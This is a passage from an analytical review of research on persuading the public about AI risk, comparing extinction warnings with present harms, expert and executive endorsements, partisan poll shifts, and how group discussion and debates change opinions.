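Since the leading harm scored exactly 100, the index is probably relative, with every other harm scored against the leader. The extinction warning's 14 doesn't measure the percentage of people who would act, or how many believe the warning. If the index is relative, the actual differences between harms could be large or small. Suppose that zero stands for people who read no warning. If reading about environmental harms made 7 per cent more people willing to act, a score of 14 would mean that reading about extinction added about 1 per cent. If the first figure were 35 per cent, the second would be about 5.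 The extinction text scored lowest, but that doesn't mean it put anyone off.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign. If Social Change Lab kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The news may also have affected the answers. Anger about child safety surged in participants' comments during the week when the scandal over sexualised images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, peaked.

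*Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a newsletter from the Contentious Politics of AI Network, instead reports that Social Change Lab found AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern and was therefore the most likely to provoke protest. If the newsletter is describing the same research, that inference is wrong, because the harm that worried people most was not the one they were readiest to act on. *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, a page from Safe to Say, a messaging service for AI campaigners, draws the opposite lesson from the trial, that an issue can be prominent in people's minds without mobilising them.

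Arguments about environmental harms may have done well because people can do something about those harms. Residents can go to a planning meeting and stop a data centre. But the Minnesota truck driver who took "Terminator" seriously said there was nothing he could do to control it.

### The case for leading with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say they believe the danger of extinction from AI is real, but they want campaigners to stop leading with it. They argue that politicians respond to issues voters rank highly, and that voters rank AI low despite three years of prominent warnings about extinction. They recommend starting with harms that people can picture in their own lives. They argue that the resulting pressure could produce rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, that would also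 reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Their main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes, and tested them using maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling for taking action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as most compelling and how often as least compelling.

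Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction were in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last. According to the abstract, this held "across all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

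Forcing people to choose avoids one weakness of ordinary ratings, which is that respondents can call every message compelling. But the scores are only relative, so they don't show how much any message moves people, or whether it moves them at all. There was no control group, and participants were predicting what would make them act, which people do badly. The theme of jobs came first, but in focus groups connected with the project, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

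Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the mental health average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often. The existential risk messages may have had a similar problem. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction are also warnings of catastrophe, yet they scored better. This fits the AI Impacts polls, where arguments about human misuse of AI did better than arguments about hostile machines.

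Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death become defensive and cling to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can connect to themselves, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

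All of this is plausible, but it is reasoning by analogy from other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. The first idea is also hard to reconcile with their best example of what engages the public: news of teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, which is also a reminder of death. Google searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose together in August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Something besides the mention of death must determine whether people look away. A known victim and a recent event are likely factors.

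They discuss one counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They argue that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, the obstacle is the lack of a precedent more than the size of the danger, and new events can reduce it. The Hugging Face hack has since given campaigners a precedent.

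### Does a softer message misstate the danger?

People who put extinction first can defend that choice whichever message wins more signatures. One reader of the LessWrong post argues that someone who believes the "real problem" is job losses or bias will look for a way to fix it and let development continue. Companies could then build ever more powerful systems as long as those systems did not show that fault. A halt to development would address the risk of extinction and also give people more time to deal with the lesser harms.

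The reader advises campaigners to tell anyone worried about those harms that the harms matter too, and that the same solution would do much to address them. This is close to Gilardi's view, quoted in a University of Zurich press release, that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Trippenbach and colleagues partly concede this, warning that a campaign about present harms could stop at parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without making powerful systems any safer. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether campaigners can steer public pressure once they have it. A law requiring safety tests might cover both chatbots that harm children and systems that could escape control, but a ban on a local data centre would probably just move the building elsewhere. Neither side offers evidence from tracking people who joined a campaign over a present harm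 to see whether they later supported rules against catastrophe.

There is some evidence that the audience matters. ControlAI, a campaign group, warned British parliamentarians directly about extinction, and more than a hundred have publicly backed its call for AI safety measures. A legislator can draft a law after hearing such a warning, whereas most members of the public have no obvious next step. But there was no comparison group that heard about jobs instead, so we can't attribute all of the parliamentarians' support to the extinction warning.

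For a researcher running a balanced session, presenting the arguments accurately matters more than mobilising people. If the people who argue for worry think extinction is the main danger, a script about unemployment misrepresents them, even if it scores well. It would also be a poor test of whether their argument changes anyone's p(doom).

### Present harms first, catastrophe second

The answer depends on whether belief, worry or willingness to act is measured. In the Zurich experiments, warnings of catastrophe slightly raised belief that AI could cause one. Warfare may cause the most worry. People were least willing to act on extinction in both the British trial and the American survey, although only the trial randomly assigned people to different harms. Policy preferences can follow yet another pattern, since Engagious found that people backed its six rules whether or not they feared a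 catastrophe.

A script can contain both kinds of harm, and the Zurich results suggest that including catastrophe reduces concern about present harms little, if at all. They are less informative about how including present harms affects concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had a group read only about present harms and then rate catastrophe, but their published argument is about the effect of the catastrophe headlines. Hearing about deepfakes first could make extinction seem more believable or more like an exaggeration.

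None of these studies tested the order Engagious used in its dial tests, which put present harms first and catastrophe later. Hoes and Gilardi gave each group only one kind of headline, the British trial compared harms with one another, and the American survey mixed its messages at random. Engagious does not report trying the reverse order.

Testing whether the order matters would be simple but would require many participants. Researchers would give everyone the same passages in a randomly assigned order, then ask about belief, worry and willingness to act. An order effect half the size of the Zurich effect on belief would be about 0.125 points on a five-point scale. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.2, roughly what the Zurich figures imply, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 1,450 people for each order. Focus groups can't include nearly that many people, but a moderator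 who varies the order could still listen for whether participants connect the two parts or treat extinction as a change of subject.

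## Do endorsements by experts and public figures change minds?

Most people cannot check an argument about superintelligent AI, so they may care who believes it. Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate rely on endorsements. But in July 2026, warnings from three company heads had little effect on the conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

### Evidence, signal or fame

An endorsement could influence a listener in at least three ways. She may treat it as evidence from someone who knows the subject, as a signal of what people on her own side think, or only as a reason to pay attention because the endorser is famous.

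In a classic experiment on credibility published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had Yale students read articles on four topics, including whether an atomic-powered submarine was feasible. Some copies credited that article to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory, and others to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across the four topics, the net shift towards the article's view was about 23 per cent for trusted sources and about 7 per cent for distrusted ones. Students learned the facts equally well from both, so the difference was not simply due to students ignoring articles from sources they distrusted.

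Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, apparently because students remembered the claim without connecting it to its source. When Hovland and Herbert Kelman reminded people of the source in a 1953 experiment, the gap came back. A moderator who measures opinion ten minutes after naming a famous scientist will therefore probably see the endorsement's effect near its peak.

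Political scientists have mostly studied endorsements as signals. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform insurance. Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls and reported in 1994 that those who knew little about the proposals but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. Many of them used the industry's support as a reason to vote no. An endorsement can thus be useful to people who dislike the endorser and push them toward the opposite position.

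John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) predicts that people who pay the most attention to politics are the most likely to adopt a view that leaders of both parties share. When the leaders disagree, these attentive people also divide most sharply along party lines, because they know their own side's position. People who ignore politics change less because they miss the leaders' signals.

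Fame seems to matter most to people who don't much care about the question. In a 1983 study, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and David Schumann showed students advertisements for a fictional razor, featuring either sports stars or ordinary Californians. Students who expected to choose a razor to take home responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded more to the stars. If the same is true of AI, a celebrity's endorsement should sway a distracted poll respondent more than a focus group participant who has to defend an opinion aloud.

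### When people learn that experts agree

The best-known theory of expert endorsement, the "gateway belief model", comes from climate research. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed it in 2015. According to the model, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change first raise their estimate of that agreement. This makes them more certain that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it, which raises their support for action. In an experiment with about 1,100 Americans, reading that 97 per cent of climate scientists agreed raised participants' estimate of the agreement by about 13 percentage points.

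Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, reanalysed the data in 2017 and called the gateway an illusion. He found that people who read the message had changed their estimate of what scientists think, but differed little from the control group in what they themselves believed or supported. Van der Linden and his co-authors replied that the model predicts small, indirect effects on support, and they published a larger replication in 2019.

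A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. Messages about scientific agreement raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but changed their own beliefs by only 0.12. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, those effects would be about 16 points and 4 points. In a 2024 experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, such a message raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and beliefs by 0.06 to 0.10. It did not directly increase support for public action.

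Kahan was right that most of the effect is lost between "scientists think so" and "I think so". The remainder is real but small.

AI researchers also lack a consensus like the 97 per cent agreement among climate scientists that humans are causing global warming. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. An honest message about expert opinion would have to say that many researchers see a serious risk but disagree widely about its size.

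### The argument from expert opinion

The argument from expert opinion may have come last in the AI Impacts polls because of its wording. Respondents were told that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%) on human extinction", a figure intended to alarm them. But most had just given a higher p(doom) themselves, with a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11 per cent.

The reader who suspected that people initially overstate their p(doom) thinks they then shifted it towards the experts' number. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the pull towards a number someone has just seen. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who had seen the wheel stop at 65 gave much higher answers than those who had seen it stop at 10, although the number was obviously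 irrelevant.

A more flattering explanation is that respondents may have deferred to the experts, whose 5 per cent figure was relevant. Someone who starts at 24 per cent and moves a quarter of the way towards the experts' figure ends at about 19 per cent, and someone who starts at 1 per cent ends at 2. The endorsement would have influenced both people, but a researcher who treated it as an argument for worry would record the first as a failure because that person's estimate fell. Respondents who deferred in this way would still have been somewhat confused, because their figure covered extinction or being "substantially disempowered", while the experts' figure covered only extinction.

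A first check would be to look separately at people who started above and below 5 per cent. If the 5 per cent figure pulls answers towards it, the first group's answers should fall and the second's should rise. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again anyway, so each group would need to be compared with people who started at the same level but read a different argument. Only about 45 people read the argument about experts, which is too few for this comparison.

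A new experiment could settle whether the number is responsible by randomly assigning people to hear that experts put the risk at 5, 20 or 50 per cent, or that experts are worried, with no number. If the number is responsible, respondents' p(doom) should rise with the figure they hear, and the version without a number should produce a higher p(doom) than the 5 per cent version. To separate anchoring from deference, other respondents would see the same figures attributed to a source with no expertise, such as a randomly chosen previous participant. If the effect is only anchoring, these figures should shift their answers just as much. Until someone runs this experiment, the AI Impacts result is a reason to avoid quoting 5 per cent to people whose own estimates are higher, but it is poor evidence that the public ignores experts.

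### The pause letter without its famous signatories

An open letter calling for a six-month pause appeared in March 2023. Kahn (2023) named its two most famous signatories in the headline, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Pollsters who asked about the pause the following month did not mention either man.

The first YouGov question about the letter drew complaints that it was one-sided. In response, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people and randomly showed each person one of three wordings. Three days after that poll ended, Rethink Priorities asked its own version, described in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023).

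| Question (April 2023) | Who supports the pause | Who objects | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, short | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, original | "More than 1,000 technology leaders" | Not mentioned | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, balanced | "More than 1,000 technology leaders" | "Critics" | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" technology leaders | "Other technology leaders" | 51% | 25% |

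Mentioning the technology leaders and their fear of "profound risks" raised support by four points. With about 333 people per wording, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −3 to +12 points, so the true effect could be nothing or fairly large. The identical question had produced 69 per cent support in YouGov's first poll, eight points more than in the second, so changes in timing, sample and the preceding questions made about twice as much difference as the endorsement. The letter had also been widely reported, so some people who got the short version probably thought of Musk anyway.

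The lower figure from Rethink Priorities is harder to interpret. Elsey and Moss wrote "some" instead of "more than 1,000" to reduce demand effects, which occur when people guess what answer the researcher wants. They think this more neutral wording may explain the lower support. They also offered a neutral option, which 20 per cent chose, but it probably explains little, since 24 per cent took no side in total, compared with about 20 per cent for YouGov's balanced version. Another possibility is that "other technology leaders" sound as qualified as the signatories, while "critics" could be anyone. But the two organisations recruited people differently, and that alone could produce a nine-point gap.

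These polls tested an anonymous crowd of technology leaders. They can't show what Musk's name would have added or taken away.

### A scientist or a newspaper

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), published by the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, reports a cleaner experiment that varied the source separately from the content, although its subject was energy use. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two texts said AI could greatly reduce the energy that buildings use, and the other two said AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries, such as Ireland. One text in each pair credited its claims to a scientist or scientific study, and the other credited the same claims to a news article.

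Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5.

| Text | Change when credited to science | Change when credited to news |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI wastes energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the texts moved the average by 20 to 30 points, while the source moved it by two at most. The negative texts also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, again with little difference between sources. The source made a statistically significant difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that could easily be chance.

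However, Brodeur and his colleagues compared two fairly similar sources, with a much weaker contrast than the one between Oppenheimer and Pravda. The news texts reported the same technical projections as the scientific ones, and a reader could reasonably assume that scientists had produced the figures in both. No text named a person, and neither source had an obvious stake in the answer. The experiment also didn't test a text without a source, so it can't show whether citing science works better than citing nobody.

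Experiments have had mixed results on whether it matters if people think a message came from a human or an AI. Tech Policy Press describes one in which everyone talked to ChatGPT, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human expert or a layperson. The conversations weakened false or unsupported beliefs, and the supposed source did not appear to matter. But *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that people were more receptive to arguments against their own views when they thought an AI had written them. This may be because people expect a machine to be impartial.

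Hardly any experiments have tested named endorsers of AI safety or AI optimism, and none appears to have given randomly chosen people the same argument with and without a name such as Geoffrey Hinton's or Yann LeCun's attached. Field used texts by well-known authors, including Stuart Russell, whom he chose partly as a "highly esteemed expert", but each author made a different argument. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* also paired each speaker with a different statement. Voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV that AI must serve the human good, and with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that it is a threat, than with the investor Marc Andreessen that it may be one of the best things people have ever made. They may have preferred the Pope and Hawley as speakers, or they may just have found the Pope's statement easier to agree with.

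### When a company head warns about his own product

People consider an endorser's motives as well as his knowledge. In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read a statement about the powers of the courts from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which was against his own interest.

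When the head of an AI company says AI could kill everyone, he appears to be arguing against his own interest, like a criminal asking for stronger courts, but listeners can still find a selfish motive. The warning may impress investors, because a dangerous product is also a powerful one. New rules could burden smaller rivals more than his own company, and a slowdown would benefit whichever company is ahead. Anita Chabria's Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* rejected the suspicion that the warnings were a ploy to raise the value of companies about to sell shares. Vice President JD Vance, however, called the executives' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse".

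Liberals found the executives more convincing than conservatives did, even though Democrats were less likely than Republicans to trust companies on safety. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 8 per cent of Democrats trusted companies to give safety enough priority, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. Liberals may have heard the executives' warnings as a confession. Someone who already thinks AI companies are reckless has good reason to believe an executive who says the technology is dangerous.

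In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that a speaker whose motives are unclear can still be persuasive if lying would be punished, if listeners can verify the claim, or if the speaker gives something up by making it. An executive who warns of extinction but keeps building AI gives up little by that standard. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up his job in September 2026 to protest against the danger. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. An experiment could show everyone the same warning and vary only whether its author is said to have resigned. Their theory predicts that the warning would be more persuasive from someone who had resigned, but some listeners might take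 him for a disgruntled former employee.

### Party and expertise in September 2026

Events in September 2026 came close to a national test of endorsements. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, a Trump donor, backed Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development. Engagious had scripted warnings from the same three men. President Trump responded by calling the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and blaming it on the "Radical Left". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign".

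Trump claims no expertise in computer science, so if Republicans followed him instead of the people building AI, party affiliation would have influenced them more than technical expertise. The parties do seem to have switched positions since 2023, when a Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Messenger's *Poll* found Trump voters more worried about AI than Biden voters.

| Poll | Opinion | Democrats* | Republicans* |
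|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI threatens humanity | 60% | 70% |
| YouGov, to 1 June 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

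*Reuters/Ipsos compared 2020 Biden and Trump voters, and Public First compared 2024 Harris and Trump voters.

The table's questions differ too much to show a trend within 2026, and the table leaves out polls showing that a party gap opened before Trump's posts. Pew Research Center (2025) found the parties about equally concerned about AI in daily life in autumn 2025. By April, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 53 per cent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. In May, Axios (2026) reported that 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year, and suggested that Trump's enthusiasm might be reassuring Republicans.

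Trump's enthusiasm for AI is one explanation for the gap. Republicans may also worry less because their party runs the government that would have to deal with the danger. Pew found them more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans who reason this way might feel the same if Trump had never mentioned AI.

CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October 2026 in which 62 per cent of voters thought AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, about the same share as in August 2025. Perhaps neither the executives nor the president changed many minds, or perhaps each moved a different group and the changes cancelled out. If Democrats had become eight points more worried and Republicans eight points less, the total would have stayed roughly the same. KSAT's *Most Americans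 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. For many of them, his calling the danger a hoax could be a reason to take it seriously, just as the insurers' support was a reason to vote no.

Many Republicans have not followed him. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 per cent of them supported stricter regulation, compared with 80 per cent of Democrats, and a third said the administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. They had also heard conflicting views from their own side. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, wanted to slow down, and Senators Hawley and Ted Cruz wanted Congress to take up the issue. Bannon also told Americans not to trust "anything" the heads of AI companies say. A message that agrees with the warning but rejects the executives may suit conservatives better than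 the endorsements Engagious tried.

Experiments on other subjects show that learning where a party or its leader stands can change people's opinions of a policy. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans in 2017 that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many moved toward the position they were told he held, especially strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics. But John Bullock found in 2011 that when people also read a detailed description of a policy, its content usually affected their opinions at least as much as their party's position did.

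Party signals probably account for part of the current gap, but there is no good evidence that they now outweigh expertise. The polls can't separate the two, because the public was exposed to Trump and the executives at the same time. Pollsters could still test Zaller's prediction by comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. If party signals are at work, the gap between Republicans and Democrats should be wider in that group than among everyone else.

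A better test would show people the same warning, attributed at random to an AI scientist, a Republican senator or nobody, and tell half of each group that Trump calls such warnings a hoax. It would need about 1,600 Republicans per version to detect a five-point difference between two versions. A focus group could also record what people say about the endorser, such as "he's only after money" or "he's not one of us". These are different objections, but a poll would count both as disagreement.

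### Experts who are not worried

The view that the danger is exaggerated also has prominent endorsers. In July, Fortune (2023) covered a letter from British experts who played down the threat and asked for professional standards and regulation instead. It also reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers known as the "godfathers" of AI, were worried. The third, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence.

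LeCun and Hinton both helped invent the technology, which should lend credibility to LeCun's reassurance as well as Hinton's warning. But listeners can question LeCun's motives because he spent more than a decade at Meta, which sells AI products. People may also discount Andreessen's optimism because he invests in AI companies. Optimism that serves the speaker's interests is less surprising than an AI executive's worry, so it lacks that advantage. The most persuasive sceptic might be an academic with no shares in an AI company, such as Arvind Narayanan, but far fewer people have heard of him.

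A fair session would match endorsers by type and could pair Hinton with LeCun, Amodei with Andreessen, and Hawley with Trump. If the moderator names three eminent scientists for one side and a venture capitalist for the other, any shift in opinion may reflect the mismatch. Matching also lets the researcher see which kind of endorser a group responds to, and whether people who call Amodei self-serving judge Andreessen by the same standard.

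Quoting one expert on each side can mislead people even when the pair is perfectly matched. Derek Koehler showed in 2016 that people who read comments from one expert on each side became worse at telling issues on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided, even though he had told them how many experts held each view. A focus group that hears one quotation from Hinton and one from LeCun may conclude that AI researchers are evenly split. The moderator can also read out the results of the survey of 2,778 researchers, but Koehler's results suggest that the two quotations may make a stronger impression than the numbers.

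## What does live debate or group discussion add?

In most of the survey experiments on AI, people read the arguments alone. Research on small groups suggests that talking can change opinions even when nobody has a better argument, and that the direction of change depends heavily on what the group thought at the start.

### Polarisation and conformity

In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published an experiment in which French secondary-school students privately rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans. Groups of four then discussed the statements and agreed on joint ratings, after which each student rated them alone again. The students began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly critical of Americans, and both attitudes were stronger at the end. Psychologists call this group polarisation, meaning that a group's average view becomes more extreme in the direction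 it already leaned, not that the group splits into camps.

There are two main explanations for why discussion can push a group further in the direction it already leans. The first is that people hear new arguments. In a group that leans towards worry, members can think of more reasons to worry than reasons not to, and each hears some that they hadn't thought of. The second is social comparison. People like to think they hold the group's values at least as firmly as everyone else. A woman who rates her worry about AI at 6 out of 10, and believes this makes her unusually concerned, may move to 8 when she finds that her neighbours said 7. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur, often together, and that the exchange of arguments tends to have the larger effect.

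Conformity is a different process, in which people move towards what others say. In the 1950s Solomon Asch had students say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several accomplices had given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the accomplices about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers down in private. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between conforming because you treat other people's answers as evidence and conforming because you don't want to stand out. People in a focus group can't check the chance of human extinction the way they could check the length of a line, so they have more reason to treat the others' answers as evidence.

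These processes can be hard to tell apart in a group that already leans towards worry. Suppose eight people rate their worry from 0 to 10, with the following possible results:

| | Individual ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 6.0 |
| After, if everyone moves towards the average | 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 |
| After, if only the two least worried give way | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 6.6 |
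| After, if the whole group polarises | 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7.0 |

The average rises in both of the last two rows, but people who were already worried become more worried only in the last row, so a researcher needs to look at those people's answers separately. If new arguments caused the rise, they should be able to name a reason they had not considered before, and a group that already knew all the arguments should hardly move. If social comparison caused it, a show of hands without discussion should produce part of the effect. If people only wanted to fit in, what they say aloud should differ from what they write down afterwards.

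The direction of the shift can also vary by question. Most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, so discussing that risk should leave a typical group more worried. But very few put AI among their two most important issues, so discussing which issues matter most might make AI seem even less of a priority to the same group.

Sorting people by outlook strengthens the effect. In a study published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in groups from their own city to discuss subjects such as an international climate treaty. After the discussions, the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in anonymous answers. Engagious also separated liberals from conservatives in its sessions on AI rules. If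 its participants talked before giving their final views, the separation may have left those views further apart than mixed groups would have.

### An hour with one speaker

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spent 13 minutes explaining why he thinks sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections Kestin had gathered beforehand. One was that chatbots learn from human writing, which may help them understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

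People answered an anonymous survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares was also the speaker, so he was helping to measure his own success. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two surveys. These people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, for their p(doom) if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

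The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. The mean is the better guide here because the median can only be the midpoint of one of the seven ranges, so it jumps by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same, so 39 per cent changed their estimate. The net shift was 26 points, compared with 5 points among people who read a single short argument in the main AI Impacts poll.

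| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The first explanation of polarisation predicts this pattern, since people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them. People at every level of familiarity had given similar estimates beforehand, so newcomers' larger rise was not simply due to having more room to rise. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

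But only 15 people said they had heard a little, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their 60 per cent runs from about 32 to 84 per cent. Attendees also rated their familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just heard a convincing new argument might well have concluded that they had known very little before. The fall among experts came from two people, too few to support an explanation.

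The larger problem is that the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book about AI killing everyone. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 59 per cent of Americans in the Rethink Priorities survey of 2023. People who would never attend such a talk might react quite differently to it. A further 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the net shift falls from 26 to 18 points.

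Chance is not a plausible explanation for 29 people moving up and only 6 moving down, as the coin-tossing test gives a p-value of about 0.0001. But there was also no control group, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of Soares's manner, the mood of the room, or the demand effect of asking the same question again straight after a persuasive talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the demand effect and note that anonymity reduces but doesn't remove it. Since they recorded the event, a researcher could randomly assign people to watch the recording alone, watch it in an audience, or watch a lecture on something else.

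### A debate with two sides

Kestin raised objections at Harvard, but nobody there was trying to win the audience over to the other view. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a two-sided debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. LeCun argued that engineers would keep AI under control because nobody would be stupid enough to build it otherwise. Mitchell called the danger ungrounded speculation that drew attention away from real harms.

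Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they were willing to change their minds. Support fell afterwards, but accounts differ on by how much. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the organiser's results page, reports a swing of three points against the motion, which implies a final vote of 64 to 36. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post written the following week, reports four points. Another early account put final support at 61 per cent, a fall of six points.

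The count itself is doubtful because the electronic voting system failed at the end of the evening and the organiser collected votes by email afterwards. The number of people who replied is unknown, and they may not have been typical of the audience. For example, people who had enjoyed seeing the favourites struggle could have been keener to vote. Some people could also have changed their minds at home before voting.

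The three-point change, even if accurate, is a net shift, and the number of people who changed their minds could have been much larger. Munk Debates (2023) missed this distinction in a notice the following week, which announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. If each side had lost 9 per cent of its supporters, about 6 of every 67 supporters of the motion would have switched to opposing it, and about 3 of every 33 opponents would have switched to supporting it. Support would have fallen from 67 to 64 per cent because the larger side had more people to lose. LeCun and Mitchell won by the rules of the contest, but the same vote could have come from two equally persuasive teams.

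Worry rose at the event where one speaker made the case and did not rise at the one where an opponent could reply, and the AI Impacts polls with counterarguments fit that pattern. But the difference may not be due to the opponent, because the events took place in different cities nearly three years apart and the audiences answered different questions. The Harvard audience chose a probability, while the Toronto audience voted yes or no. Someone who went from 50 to 70 per cent counted as a change at Harvard, but might have voted for the motion both times in Toronto.

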